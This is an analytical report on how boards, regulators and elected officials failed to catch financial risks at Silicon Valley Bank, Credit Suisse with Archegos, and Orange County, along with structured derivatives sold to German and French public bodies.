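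A bank's model offsets such losses with the benefit of cheap deposits, which are worth more to the bank when rates are high, as long as customers leave their money there. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds that lose $5 billion if rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes deposits will stay for two years, it might count a benefit of $2 billion and report a net loss of $3 billion. With the same bonds and customers, assuming four years would raise the benefit to $4 billion and reduce the reported loss to $1 billion.

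Silicon Valley Bank had broken its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank dealt with a breach in April 2022 by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would last. The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive". Customers have more reason to move their money when rates are rising. The bank also removed hedges against higher rates.

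The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers, its directors and the Fed's own supervisors. The full board had not received adequate information about the bank's risks, but the directors were also uninformed partly because they had set risk measures that showed little of its weaknesses. Unlike JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, the change to assuming that deposits would stay longer was deliberate, so the directors could have questioned it if managers had shown them the results under both the old and new assumptions.

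### American guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan changed its VaR model. According to RiskTemplate (2026), the guidance covered governance, validation, outcomes analysis (comparing a model's forecasts with what happened) and "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough knowledge and authority to get a model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers knew enough to find several faults in the new model, but they let it go into use anyway.

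On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The new version still covers validation, outcomes analysis and governance, but is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

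The guidance excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. It should still cover a model like JPMorgan's, because its spreadsheets applied statistical theory, but a bank could be tempted to treat a single formula as arithmetic. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, with exceptions for urgent business needs if other controls are in place, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A bank that has just broken a limit could easily claim urgency, so a sensible control would be to keep applying the old model and limit until the review is finished.

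The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The OCC calls both "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance still covers other AI models. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out the controls for agentic AI themselves. The agencies said in April 2026 that they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

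## Ignored warnings at Credit Suisse before the Archegos default

Nobody told JPMorgan's directors about the broken limits, and the bank's regulator ignored the notices it received. Both are failures of escalation, which means passing a warning up to someone with the power to act on it. A warning may stop below the board, or it may reach someone who could act but does nothing. There may also be no warning to pass on because nobody sees the danger, as with the UBS risk staff who trusted their AAA tranches. A manager who ignores a warning needs a deadline for acting on it, enforced by someone outside the business.

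Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The board appointed a committee of four directors to investigate with the law firm Paul, Weiss. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) concluded that the risks were "identified" and "conspicuous", which suggests that the bank's overseers could have understood them.

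Archegos was a family office that invested the private wealth of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. His earlier firm, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and Hong Kong later banned him from trading there for four years. Credit Suisse kept him as a client after two largely perfunctory reviews. The bank's credit staff listed "fraud risk" and poor risk management among Archegos's weaknesses, but raised the firm's credit rating several times as Hwang's wealth grew.

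### Total return swaps and static margin

Archegos made most of its later bets through total return swaps. In such a swap on a share, the client pays the bank interest, the bank pays the client if the share price rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the share itself, so its gain on the share covers what it owes the client after a rise. As long as the client pays, the bank earns the interest and has little exposure to the share price. If the price falls and the client cannot pay, the bank bears the loss on the share.

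Two kinds of margin protect the bank. Variation margin settles each day's gains and losses between the two sides. Initial margin is a deposit that should cover any further fall in the share price between the client's default and the bank's sale of the shares. Under dynamic margining, the bank recalculates this deposit as prices and the client's portfolio change. Archegos's swaps had static margin, so the deposit stayed the same in dollars, typically for two years.

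Rising share prices made Archegos look richer but reduced the bank's protection against a fall. Suppose a client deposits $7.50 on a $100 position and the price doubles. The bank owes the client the $100 gain, which the client can withdraw and use for new bets. The $7.50 deposit now covers only 3.75 percent of a $200 position. If the price then falls 20 percent, to $160, and the client cannot pay, the bank loses $40 less the deposit, or $32.50. It would have lost $12.50 if the same percentage fall had come at the start. If the bank had required a deposit of 20 percent and updated it as the price rose, it would have held $40 and lost nothing.

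### The margin cut of 2019

Until 2019, Archegos posted an average margin of about 20 percent on its swaps with Credit Suisse. That May it asked to post less, saying that another bank required lower margins, and Credit Suisse cut the standard margin to 7.5 percent.

The decision was defensible at the time. Archegos's swaps were then mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it had bought through another part of the bank. The bank calculated that its total margin would be almost three times its exposure in a severe crash. Archegos also agreed to post extra margin on any holding larger than two days' average trading in the share, and the bank soon gained the right to raise margins at its discretion. But its staff never charged the extra margin on large holdings, and apparently nobody set up a way to track those holdings.

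By May 2020, Archegos's swaps had become, on balance, bets on rising prices, so they added to the risk of its other holdings. The reason for the discount no longer applied, but Credit Suisse kept the discount in place. By September, the average margin on the swaps was 5.9 percent.

### A year of broken limits

Credit Suisse had two main limits on Archegos. One capped potential exposure, a model's estimate of the most the bank could lose in a default, ignoring the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The other capped the bank's loss in a hypothetical market crash, after subtracting margin. In the severe version of the crash, share prices fell 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in Japan and emerging markets.

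| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million against a limit of $20 million | Business "comfortable" with existing margins |
| July 2020 | Crash loss of $828 million against a limit of $250 million | Discussed new margin rules but never introduced them |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of $528 million | Switched to a milder crash test |
| January 2021 | Credit rating cut from BB- to B+ | Raised both limits |
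| February 2021 | Existing dynamic margin rules would require $3 billion more on the swaps | Drew up softer rules |

The staff had some excuse for discounting potential exposure, because the bank had changed the model in January 2020 and the new figures contained errors. But the crash test also showed a large breach. At the end of August, the head of the unit that set margins asked to test Archegos against a 20 percent fall instead of a 30 percent one. The independent credit risk staff agreed, and the result was still nearly twice Archegos's limit. Risk managers told the UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, that such a switch was rare (*Final Notice*, 2023).

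Even the severe test missed the risk that only the shares Archegos held would fall, because it assumed that all shares in a market would fall by the same percentage. Credit Suisse encouraged Archegos to add bets against whole share indices, which improved the test result. A fund that has bet $10 billion on a few shares and $8 billion against the index loses $600 million if everything falls 30 percent, but $3 billion if only its own shares do.

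The credit staff had the information to see this. In December 2020 Archegos told them that its five largest holdings came to 175 percent of its capital, or roughly $17 billion on capital of about $9.8 billion. It had also told them that its positions at other banks resembled those at Credit Suisse, so in a crisis several banks would sell the same shares.

### Two committee meetings

In September 2020 the credit analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that the margin-setting unit was "run by a salesperson learning the role". Its new head had spent 13 years in sales and marketing and had handled the Archegos account. The supervisor agreed that the unit was doing too little, but when they pressed it, they were told it was making progress.

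The credit staff then took Archegos to a new committee, which Credit Suisse had set up after another fund, Malachite, defaulted in March 2020 and cost the bank $214 million. Its job was to examine clients whose risk was large compared with the revenue they brought in, and its members included the investment bank's chief risk officer and its head of equities. At their first meeting, late that September, they discussed Archegos's concentrated holdings and decided to revisit the client later, but set no date for ending the breaches.

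The committee next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021. By then Archegos's swap positions with Credit Suisse totalled $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. The committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margining within a couple of weeks or, if that stalled, to ask for another $250 million in margin. Even the softer rules the bank had already proposed to Archegos would have required about $1.3 billion.

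The business had resisted a larger collateral demand in February, arguing that asking for $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Losing the client would have saved Credit Suisse billions. The argument was poor even without hindsight, because a client who would leave over adequate collateral is probably staying for the lenient terms.

Archegos ignored the margin proposal and, between 11 and 19 March, withdrew $2.4 billion of accumulated gains from Credit Suisse. The contract required the bank to pay, but it also let the bank raise initial margin on three days' notice. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that the bank considered using this right, which might have let it keep some or all of the money.

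The following week, Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply, including the media company ViacomCBS. On 24 March Credit Suisse prepared a margin call of $2.7 billion, and Archegos said it could not pay. That evening, the investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer learned about Archegos for the first time that either could recall. The next day Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It asked them to wait while it sold its positions slowly, but they refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default on 26 March.

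### What the board did and did not receive

The Credit Suisse inquiry found no evidence that anybody on the committee had told more senior executives or the board about Archegos. The bank's rules did little to require it. Breaches of the crash limit above $125 million went to the investment bank's chief risk officer, but only those above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer. In the summer of 2020 Archegos was about $600 million over its limit. The rules considered only the size of a breach and ignored how many months it had lasted.

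Some warnings also failed to reach senior managers in full. In October 2020 senior risk managers in Britain approved a temporary crash limit of $900 million for Archegos at the subsidiary that held its swaps. This was only $100 million less than the subsidiary allowed for AAA-rated clearing houses and important governments. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that UK credit staff had identified drawbacks but left them out of the request, which the managers approved the day they received it.

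The board knew about Malachite and had demanded an investigation and further audits. One of those audits, in October 2020, gave the bank's oversight of this kind of credit risk a "C-" and counted just over 1,000 unresolved limit breaches. A director who read it could have asked for a list of the largest breaches.

Risk.net's opinion article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* identifies another way warnings might have reached the bank's leaders. American rules required a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risk exposures. The inquiry did not discuss these reports, or a bank-wide committee that was supposed to report important risks to the executive board. The chief financial officer sat on that committee and also ran the two British subsidiaries that held the swaps. Risk.net has since corrected the article's account of which executives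 supervised the swaps, but not its point about the quarterly reports. The article did not establish who reviewed those reports or whether they mentioned Archegos.

This gap matters because directors led the inquiry, which blamed people below the board. But two regulators broadly support its account. The Federal Reserve's order, as quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse's Archegos failures*, refers to "repeated escalation of red flags by staff to multiple levels of management". The Prudential Regulation Authority found limited evidence that news of the breaches had reached global senior management.

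On this evidence, the board was uninformed about Archegos, though it had reason to suspect that the bank's limits were not working. The committee was mostly unwilling to act, since its members had seen the breaches and low margins but still set no firm deadline in September. Some managers may instead have been unskilled, as the inquiry did not settle whether people in the business had ignored the risk or lacked the competence to understand it.

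### Why some banks lost little

Archegos cost its banks about $10 billion, and Credit Suisse bore more than half. Nomura reportedly lost nearly $3 billion and Morgan Stanley about $900 million, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank lost little or nothing. These banks had financed the same client and many of the same shares, so better insight into the companies is unlikely to explain why some lost much less.

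Speed was one difference. When several banks have to sell the same shares, the first sellers get the best prices. Investors accused Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley of using what they knew about Archegos's cash shortage to sell billions of dollars of its favourite shares, as Stempel reported for Reuters. An appeals court rejected the claims in September 2025. It held that the banks had dealt with Archegos at arm's length and owed it no fiduciary duty, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025). Their contracts entitled them to sell once Archegos defaulted, according to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers*.

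Credit Suisse also required less collateral than other banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that by February 2021 it should have been obvious to Credit Suisse that it was offering Archegos better terms than they were. A board can set a minimum margin in advance, even though it cannot count on its bank being first to sell. Credit Suisse's existing rules would have required another $3 billion in collateral, more than half of its eventual loss. Archegos might have been able to pay, since in February it reported $6.6 billion in free cash and surplus margin. But the credit analyst feared that if several banks raised their margins together, they could force Archegos to sell.

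### Convictions and penalties

American authorities arrested Hwang and his former finance chief, Patrick Halligan, on charges of racketeering and securities fraud, according to Investment International's *Credit Suisse receives record fine over Archegos failures*. A New York jury convicted both men in July 2024. A judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison that November, and he appealed. Prosecutors said Archegos had lied to banks about its portfolio, and investigators in the Credit Suisse inquiry also thought it likely that Archegos had deceived the bank. Deception helps explain why Credit Suisse did not know how much Archegos held elsewhere, but the bank could see the thin margins on its own swaps.

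In July 2023 the Federal Reserve (2023) fined the bank $268.5 million and ordered it to improve its management of counterparty risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority also imposed its highest fine ever, £87 million after a 30 percent discount for settling early. It found that the bank's British subsidiaries had failed to act with due skill and care, to act prudently, to have effective risk systems, and to organise their affairs responsibly.

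FINMA, the Swiss regulator, concluded its own proceedings at the same time. It found serious and systematic breaches of financial market law and ordered corrective measures, but it has no power to impose fines. UBS had taken over Credit Suisse the month before, after the bank's collapse, so UBS and its shareholders bore the other regulators' fines. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its order on 12 May 2026.

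## Elected supervisors and Orange County's leveraged fund

At Credit Suisse, managers wanted the fees from Archegos, and the board's job was to restrain them. Under political oversight, elected officials answer for an investment fund and usually spend what it earns, so the overseers want the income themselves. An elected official who insists on less risk has to cut services or raise taxes, often before an election, while a bank director who does so may have to defend a smaller dividend.

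Orange County, California, is the closest historical case to a legislature overseeing a public fund. Five elected supervisors passed the budget for a county of more than 2.5 million residents, and the treasurer, Robert Citron, invested the county's money. Citron's fund lost more than a fifth of its deposits, and on 6 December 1994 the county filed for what was then the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history.

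### Powers the supervisors delegated

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated the supervisors' conduct. According to the SEC's *Report of Investigation in the Matter of County of Orange, California* (1996), state law let them audit any officer who handled county money, supervise the treasurer's official conduct, invest county funds, approve the budget and borrow. In 1985 they delegated the power to invest to Citron but remained ultimately responsible, and he then had to send them a monthly report of his transactions. Voters elected the treasurer separately, so the supervisors could not simply dismiss him, but they could presumably have taken back the power to invest.

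Most of the money in the fund did not belong to the county. A separate SEC order, *In the Matter of County of Orange, California* (1996), divides the $7.6 billion of deposits into $2.3 billion from the county, $1.6 billion from local bodies that were legally required to use the fund, and $3.7 billion from others that chose to.

### Reverse repurchase agreements and inverse floaters

In a reverse repurchase agreement, a fund sells a bond to a broker for cash and promises to buy it back at a set price, usually within 180 days. In effect, the fund has borrowed money and pledged the bond as collateral. The California State Auditor's 1995 report *Orange County* shows how Citron repeated this borrowing. The county buys a $1 million Treasury security, borrows $980,000 against it and buys a second bond. It borrows $960,000 against the second bond, buys a third and borrows $940,000 against that. It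 now has $3.88 million of assets and $2.88 million of debt.

The county profits as long as the bonds pay more than the loans cost, for example when the bonds pay 7 percent and the loans cost 5 percent. But it has to renew the loans every few months at the current interest rate, while the bonds keep paying the old rate for years.

An inverse floater is a note that pays less interest when market rates rise. One might pay 9 percent minus LIBOR, a benchmark rate for loans between banks, so that it pays 6 percent when LIBOR is 3 percent and 4 percent when LIBOR is 5 percent. Holding $100 of this note is equivalent to holding $200 of bonds that pay a fixed 4.5 percent and owing $100 at LIBOR. This built-in leverage makes the note's price fall roughly twice as far as an ordinary bond's when rates rise. Fortune's *The Culprits of Orange County* (2012) notes that the fund owned almost no derivative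 contracts, only securities with derivatives inside them. A list of holdings would have shown these notes as debts of safe borrowers, such as government-sponsored agencies.

### The arithmetic of the loss

By the end of November 1994, Citron had borrowed $13.0 billion on top of the $7.6 billion of deposits. The $20.6 billion portfolio was leveraged 2.7 to 1 (20.6 ÷ 7.6), not counting the leverage inside the inverse floaters.

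Duration measures how sensitive a bond is to interest rates. A bond with a duration of three years loses about 3 percent of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Jorion (2004), in *Philippe Jorion's Orange County Case*, a teaching exercise by a finance professor, multiplies the duration of the securities by the fund's leverage and then by the rise in rates, which was about three points in 1994. The state auditor's consultants calculated that the year's rate changes would have cost depositors 22.2 percent of their money. That implies a duration of 7.4 years for the fund as a whole, or 2.7 years for the securities before borrowing:

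7.4 × 3 = 22.2%, and 22.2% of $7.6 billion = $1.69 billion.

An earlier figure gives nearly the same answer. In October 1992 and again in January 1993, Citron received advice that the fund's duration was seven years. Multiplying seven by a three-point rise in interest rates gives a loss of 21 percent, or $1.6 billion. He therefore had the number he needed to estimate this loss almost two years before the bankruptcy.

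The published losses differ mainly because they come from different dates or cover different owners.

| Loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Paper loss the county announced on 1 December 1994 |
| $2.02 billion | Estimate later that month |
| $1.69 billion | Revised estimate in January 1995, often rounded to $1.7 billion |
| $1.63 billion | Loss the county later reported from selling the portfolio |
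| $600 million | The county's own share |

None of these figures subtracts the extra interest that the fund had earned in earlier years.

### A budget that depended on the fund

The supervisors could decide how to spend only about 12 percent of the county's $3.7 billion budget. Investment income supplied 7.4 percent of this discretionary budget in 1991–92 and 12.4 percent the next year. For 1994–95 the supervisors budgeted $162 million of investment income, or 35 percent of the discretionary budget. Over the same period, the share from property taxes fell from 52.8 percent to 25.4 percent. The Orange County Grand Jury (2013) reports that interest made up 12 percent of the county's total revenue in 1994, compared with 3 percent in other California counties.

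The county even borrowed to invest. Interest rates had been rising since February 1994, but in July the county sold $600 million of notes and put the proceeds into Citron's fund, hoping to earn more than it paid the noteholders. The county's auditor-controller, Steve Lewis, had warned in May that it could not rely on interest income in the long term, and he warned in August that this income was its largest source of discretionary revenue. The county lost $600 million, more than its entire discretionary budget of $462.5 million.

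### Warnings from 1985 to 1994

In 1985 a county grand jury, a panel of citizens that reviews local government, found "little or no review" of Citron's investments by the supervisors, the chief administrator or the auditor. But it thought he was using his investment instruments effectively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warnings Going Back to 1982 Went Unheeded* (1994). The jurors worried about losing his experience because he personally managed more than $1 billion and had not documented his methods.

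Two years later, Lewis's auditors proposed an oversight committee that would include a supervisor and possibly a knowledgeable member of the public. Citron objected that the committee would take investing away from "those most capable" and slow his decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials Say Citron Resisted Plans for Oversight Committee* quotes an unnamed official in the auditor's office who said that informal attempts to convene the committee failed and that it "died a quiet death". The official also said that the supervisors paid no attention to the proposal.

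In August 1993 Lewis sent the supervisors an audit of Citron's office for 1991. The Orange County Auditor-Controller's *Independent Auditor's Report* (1993) found that the treasurer had knowingly exceeded legal limits to raise returns, for instance by holding $125 million of Chrysler notes with ratings below the legal minimum. Lewis marked it "Not for Board Agenda", which kept it out of the papers for the public meeting. Two supervisors later admitted receiving the audit but could not remember it. Even a careful reader would have learned only that Citron had broken rules, because the audit did not discuss leverage or the effect of rising interest rates.

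John Moorlach, an accountant who ran against Citron in the spring of 1994, warned that the strategy was too risky and highly vulnerable to changes in interest rates. The supervisors knew about his criticism, but the SEC found that they did not investigate it. They had some reason to doubt him, because a challenger benefits from alarming voters, and Lewis had publicly endorsed Citron. Citron also had years of high returns behind him, though such a record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare loss. Still, the supervisors could have tested Moorlach's claim by asking Citron how much the fund would lose if rates rose three percentage points.

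### Could the supervisors have understood?

The supervisors testified that they had not understood the strategy or the danger to the fund's principal. "We're not Wall Street brokers," Harriett Wieder, who had been on the board since 1978, told the Los Angeles Times. She said nobody had told her that Citron had stopped sending the monthly reports in 1991.

Citron had also misled the supervisors. In September 1993 he wrote to them that for six months he had avoided structured notes, the category that includes inverse floaters, to protect against rising interest rates. The California State Auditor found that he had bought more than $340 million of inverse floaters in those months and another $350 million before the end of September. He and his assistant also secretly moved $92.9 million of other depositors' interest into a county account. By September 1994 his office's own reports showed a loss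 of more than $565 million on part of the portfolio, but the SEC does not mention these reports when it describes the papers the supervisors received.

The supervisors therefore did not know about the losses as they grew. This was partly their own fault, because they were legally entitled to monthly reports and did nothing when the reports stopped. But they did have the essential facts about the strategy. In a statement in September 1993, Citron told them that he used leverage of about 2 to 1, that he was counting on interest rates to stay low for three years, and that in his opinion there was no risk of losing principal. A skilled reader would have noticed the contradiction, since a fund that depends on low rates will lose money if rates rise, and this suggests that the supervisors lacked the skill to assess the strategy.

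The risk could have been checked. Jorion reports that the county hired a consulting firm, Capital Market Risk Advisors, on 3 November 1994, and that the firm warned of the loss within a week.

It is harder to show that the supervisors were unwilling to confront the risk, because no document in the SEC's account shows that any of them saw the danger and kept quiet. But during three months of 1994 they approved about $1.3 billion of new borrowing on the "consent calendar", a list of items that a board passes together without debate. No supervisor recalled reading the draft documents for investors. They also had a strong reason not to ask about the risk, since a safer fund would have left a large hole in the budget. For the same reason, a clear explanation that summer might not have changed their votes. Even after the bankruptcy, voters overwhelmingly rejected a half-cent tax, according to The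 Bond Buyer's *Timeline of Significant Events in the Orange County Bankruptcy*.

The SEC concluded in a report that the supervisors had failed in their duties under the antifraud laws, because they approved documents for investors that omitted how heavily the county relied on the fund. The supervisors accepted the report's publication without admitting or denying its findings. The district attorney also tried to remove two of them, William Steiner and Roger Stanton, for "willful misconduct". The state appeals court threw out the charges in *Steiner v. Superior Court* (Wallin, 1996), holding that such misconduct requires knowledge of the facts that call for action. Under that test, an official who never asked about the fund was safer from removal than one who asked, understood the answer and did nothing.

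### Was the bankruptcy necessary?

The county sold most of the portfolio by late January 1995, which turned its paper loss into a real one. In *The Orange County Bankruptcy and Its Aftermath* (1996), the Nobel prize-winning economist Merton Miller argued that the sale was a mistake, an argument he later published with David Ross. He calculated that on 1 December 1994 the fund's assets were worth about $6 billion more than its debts. The fund had more than $640 million in cash, and each month it earned $94 million in interest and paid $62 million on its loans. Miller estimated that if the county had kept the portfolio, it would have gained about $1.8 billion in value by March 1996, more than the fund had lost.

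Merrill Lynch, Citron's main broker, paid for the study while the county was suing it for $2 billion. The arithmetic may still be right, but it depends on lenders renewing their loans until the securities matured. The chairman of the supervisors said that investment banks had just refused to renew $1.2 billion of these loans. Miller answered that the collateral was typically worth more than the loan, so a lender could settle the debt by selling it. But selling it would make the fund's loss permanent.

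Kearns writes in *Accountability Entrepreneurial Public Management* that creditors sold $11 billion of collateral before the county filed for bankruptcy, but Miller, who had the county's transaction records, puts most of the sales after the filing. Miller's timing is better supported, and it strengthens his case that the filing set off the sales.

The recovery also depended on interest rates. At market prices on 1 December, the fund had $18.9 billion of assets and $5.9 billion left after its debts, so its leverage had risen to 3.2 to 1. With the same duration as before, another one-point rise in rates would have cost about $500 million, or nearly 9 percent of the $5.9 billion. Rates fell in 1995, but Jorion points out that very few observers had expected them to fall so fast. Miller makes a good case that the fund was solvent, but his argument that it could safely have waited is weaker. The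 supervisors had five days between announcing the loss and filing for bankruptcy, and they had not seen a monthly report in three years.

### Reforms and how long they lasted

Citron resigned and in April 1995 pleaded guilty to six felony counts, though investigators found no sign that he had profited personally. The supervisors appointed Moorlach to replace him, and Moorlach moved the fund into conservative investments. The state auditor urged the legislature to limit reverse repurchase agreements to 20 percent of a local government's portfolio. Under that limit, Citron could have borrowed at most $1.9 billion against his $7.6 billion of deposits, and the same securities would have lost less than $800 million in 1994. California later amended its Government Code to impose a 20 percent cap and ban local agencies from buying inverse floaters.

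The county also created a committee to oversee the treasurer. Kroll Associates, a consulting firm working for the grand jury, recommended politically neutral members because their ability to speak out mattered as much as their knowledge of investments (Los Angeles Times, *Grand Jury Blames O.C. Bankruptcy on Supervisors*). While the committee was in place, the county at one time had more than $800 million invested in structured investment vehicles, companies that borrow for short periods to buy longer-term debt. The Orange County Grand Jury (2009) called this an "imprudent pursuit of yield" and said the county had forgotten the lessons of the past.

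Before the bankruptcy, auditors reviewed the treasurer's controls only every four years. They later checked the treasurer's compliance with the investment rules annually, but the Orange County Internal Audit Department's *Annual Audit of Treasurer's Investment Compliance* (2011), which covered 2009 and found two material breaches, came out more than 16 months after that year ended. Lewis's audit of 1991 had taken 19 months.

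Another reform moved the internal auditors from the auditor-controller's office to the supervisors, because prosecutors thought the auditors had been too close to the treasurer's staff. By late 2014, after the auditors had criticised senior officials, the supervisors were considering moving them back, according to Voice of OC, a local news organisation. The supervisors voted 3–2 to postpone the decision.

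## Public bodies that bought derivatives they could not value

Orange County's supervisors left the choice of securities to their treasurer. Thousands of European public bodies themselves signed derivative contracts with banks, and many that lost money later said they had not understood the contracts. Whether this helped them in court depended on the legal question the judge had to decide.

Legal capacity is the power to make a contract that courts will enforce. A contract is suitable if it serves the buyer's purpose and the buyer can afford the possible losses. A buyer gives informed consent by agreeing after understanding what the contract could cost and roughly how likely that is. If a statute lets a town sign swaps and the right official signs one, the town is bound by it even if nobody in the town hall can explain the payment formula. In that case, the town had legal capacity but did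 not give informed consent.

### A swap worth minus €80,000 on the day of signing

In February 2005 Deutsche Bank sold a five-year contract called a CMS spread ladder swap to Ille, a mid-sized German washroom hygiene company. Ille was private, but local authorities were also among the main buyers of interest-rate swaps, according to Mondaq's *Interest rate swap judgement by the BGH*. The terms below come from *Bankenhaftung aus Anlageberatung* (2011), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH).

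The two sides calculated their payments on a notional €2 million. Deutsche Bank paid 3 percent a year throughout. Ille paid 1.5 percent in the first year, which left it €30,000 ahead. After that, Ille's rate changed every six months:

new rate = previous rate + 3 × (threshold − spread), but never below zero.

The spread is the ten-year interest rate minus the two-year rate. It was 1.02 percentage points when the bank advised Ille, and the bank forecast that it would widen. The table shows Ille's annual rate in two cases, one where the spread stays at 1.02 points and one where it drops to 0.20 points after the first year and stays there.

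| Half-year starting | Threshold | Ille's rate, spread 1.02 | Ille's rate, spread 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 1.00 | 1.44% | 3.90% |
| August 2006 | 1.00 | 1.38% | 6.30% |
| February 2007 | 0.85 | 0.87% | 8.25% |
| August 2007 | 0.85 | 0.36% | 10.20% |
| February 2008 | 0.70 | 0% | 11.70% |
| August 2008 | 0.70 | 0% | 13.20% |
| February 2009 | 0.55 | 0% | 14.25% |
| August 2009 | 0.55 | 0% | 15.30% |

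Over five years, Ille gains about €230,000 in the first case and loses about €561,000 in the second. In the second case, its rate keeps rising long after the spread has stopped changing, because each new rate starts from the previous one. Ille could not gain more than €270,000, since its own rate could not fall below zero, but its possible loss was unlimited.

A bank values such a swap at signing by using market interest rates to simulate what each side will pay, then converting those payments into today's money. On that basis, Ille's side of the contract was worth about minus €80,000, or minus 4 percent of the notional amount. If the two cases in the table were the only possible ones, the swap would be fair with a 29 percent chance of the bad case. The market-based value of minus €80,000 implies a chance of about 39 percent.

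Deutsche Bank had deliberately built this gap into the formula, and could turn it into an immediate profit by passing its side of the contract to other traders. It did not tell Ille this. Ille could not easily have run the simulation itself, but it could have asked another bank how much it would charge to take over the contract.

The spread began to narrow in the autumn of 2005. In January 2007 Ille paid €566,850 to get out.

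### Ille's director, who admitted he had not understood

Ille's managing director told the appeal court in Frankfurt that he had agreed to the swap without understanding the model behind it. The court held this against him. It reasoned that someone who signs an important contract without understanding its consequences is knowingly taking a risk. It also expected the company's economist, who had attended the sales meetings, to understand the formula.

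In March 2011 the Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision and ordered Deutsche Bank to pay €541,074 plus interest. It held that when a bank advises a client on such a complex product, it must ensure that the client knows essentially as much about the risk as the bank does. A degree in economics did not prove that Ille's economist knew the risks of this swap, and being able to repeat the arithmetic was not enough either. City AM's *Deutsche Bank to pay damages over swaps* reports that the presiding judge compared repeating the arithmetic to reading a poem without understanding it.

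Deutsche Bank lost because it had advised Ille while hiding a serious conflict of interest, the €80,000, so the court did not need to decide whether the bank had explained the risks well enough. The court also presumed that Ille would have refused the swap if it had known about the conflict, and left it to the bank to prove otherwise.

According to Allen & Overy's *Bank must disclose initial negative market value of swaps in two-party scenarios*, the judges later extended the rule to simple swaps where the bank giving the advice is also the counterparty. But a buyer that knew about the negative value has a weaker claim. Reed Smith's *New decision on banks duties re interest rate swaps* (2016) describes a municipality that had won on appeal, only for the Federal Court to send the case back because the lower court had not properly considered the bank's argument that the municipality knew about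 the negative value.

### French loans with a low rate until after the election

French local governments took on similar risks through structured loans, which combine an ordinary loan with a bet on a market price. Pérignon and Vallée (2016), in *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation*, give a typical example. A council pays 2 percent interest for three years. For the next twelve it pays

2% + (1 − x) ÷ x,

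where x is the price of a dollar in Swiss francs, and the second part counts only when x is below 1. In July 2011 a dollar cost about 0.80 francs, so the rate was 2% + 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 27%. On a €10 million loan, yearly interest would have gone from €200,000 to €2.7 million.

Accounting rules made the low opening rate attractive. French local governments may not borrow to cover operating costs, which include interest, so a lower rate helped them balance the budget without raising taxes. They did not have to tell voters which loans were structured, or record a loss when the bet went wrong, until the higher interest fell due.

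Pérignon and Vallée used data on the debts of nearly 300 of the largest local governments at the end of 2007. More than 72 percent of these governments had structured loans, which made up 20 percent of their total debt. The researchers also used a leaked file from Dexia, the main lender, on €23.7 billion of structured loans to 2,741 public bodies between 2000 and 2009. By the end of 2009 these borrowers had paper losses of about €4 billion.

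Many of the borrowers faced elections in March 2008, but regions, hospitals and public housing bodies did not. Compared with these bodies, the borrowers facing elections were about 10 percent more likely to take out a structured loan before the vote than after it. Towns without an entrenched governing party were 8 percent more likely to use structured loans than towns with one. Among the largest local governments, the most indebted quarter were more than twice as likely to use structured loans as the least indebted quarter.

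The loans may also have helped mayors keep their jobs, but the evidence for this is weaker. A direct comparison shows no clear link with re-election, perhaps because towns in financial trouble were more likely both to borrow this way and to vote out their leaders. Pérignon and Vallée therefore estimated the effect using each town's distance to the nearest Dexia branch. Distance affected whether a town took a structured loan, and they assume it had no other effect on the vote. By this estimate, the loans raised the governing party's chance of re-election and held down local taxes. But towns far from a branch tend to be rural, and could differ in ways that the study's controls for population miss.

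A deputy mayor of Saint-Étienne told a parliamentary committee that he could not read the information he received because he was not a financial expert. Pérignon and Vallée doubt that ignorance explains the market for structured loans as a whole. Among towns of similar size, mayors from professions that require more education used the loans more than other mayors did. Large cities, which can afford advisers, also used them more than smaller towns did.

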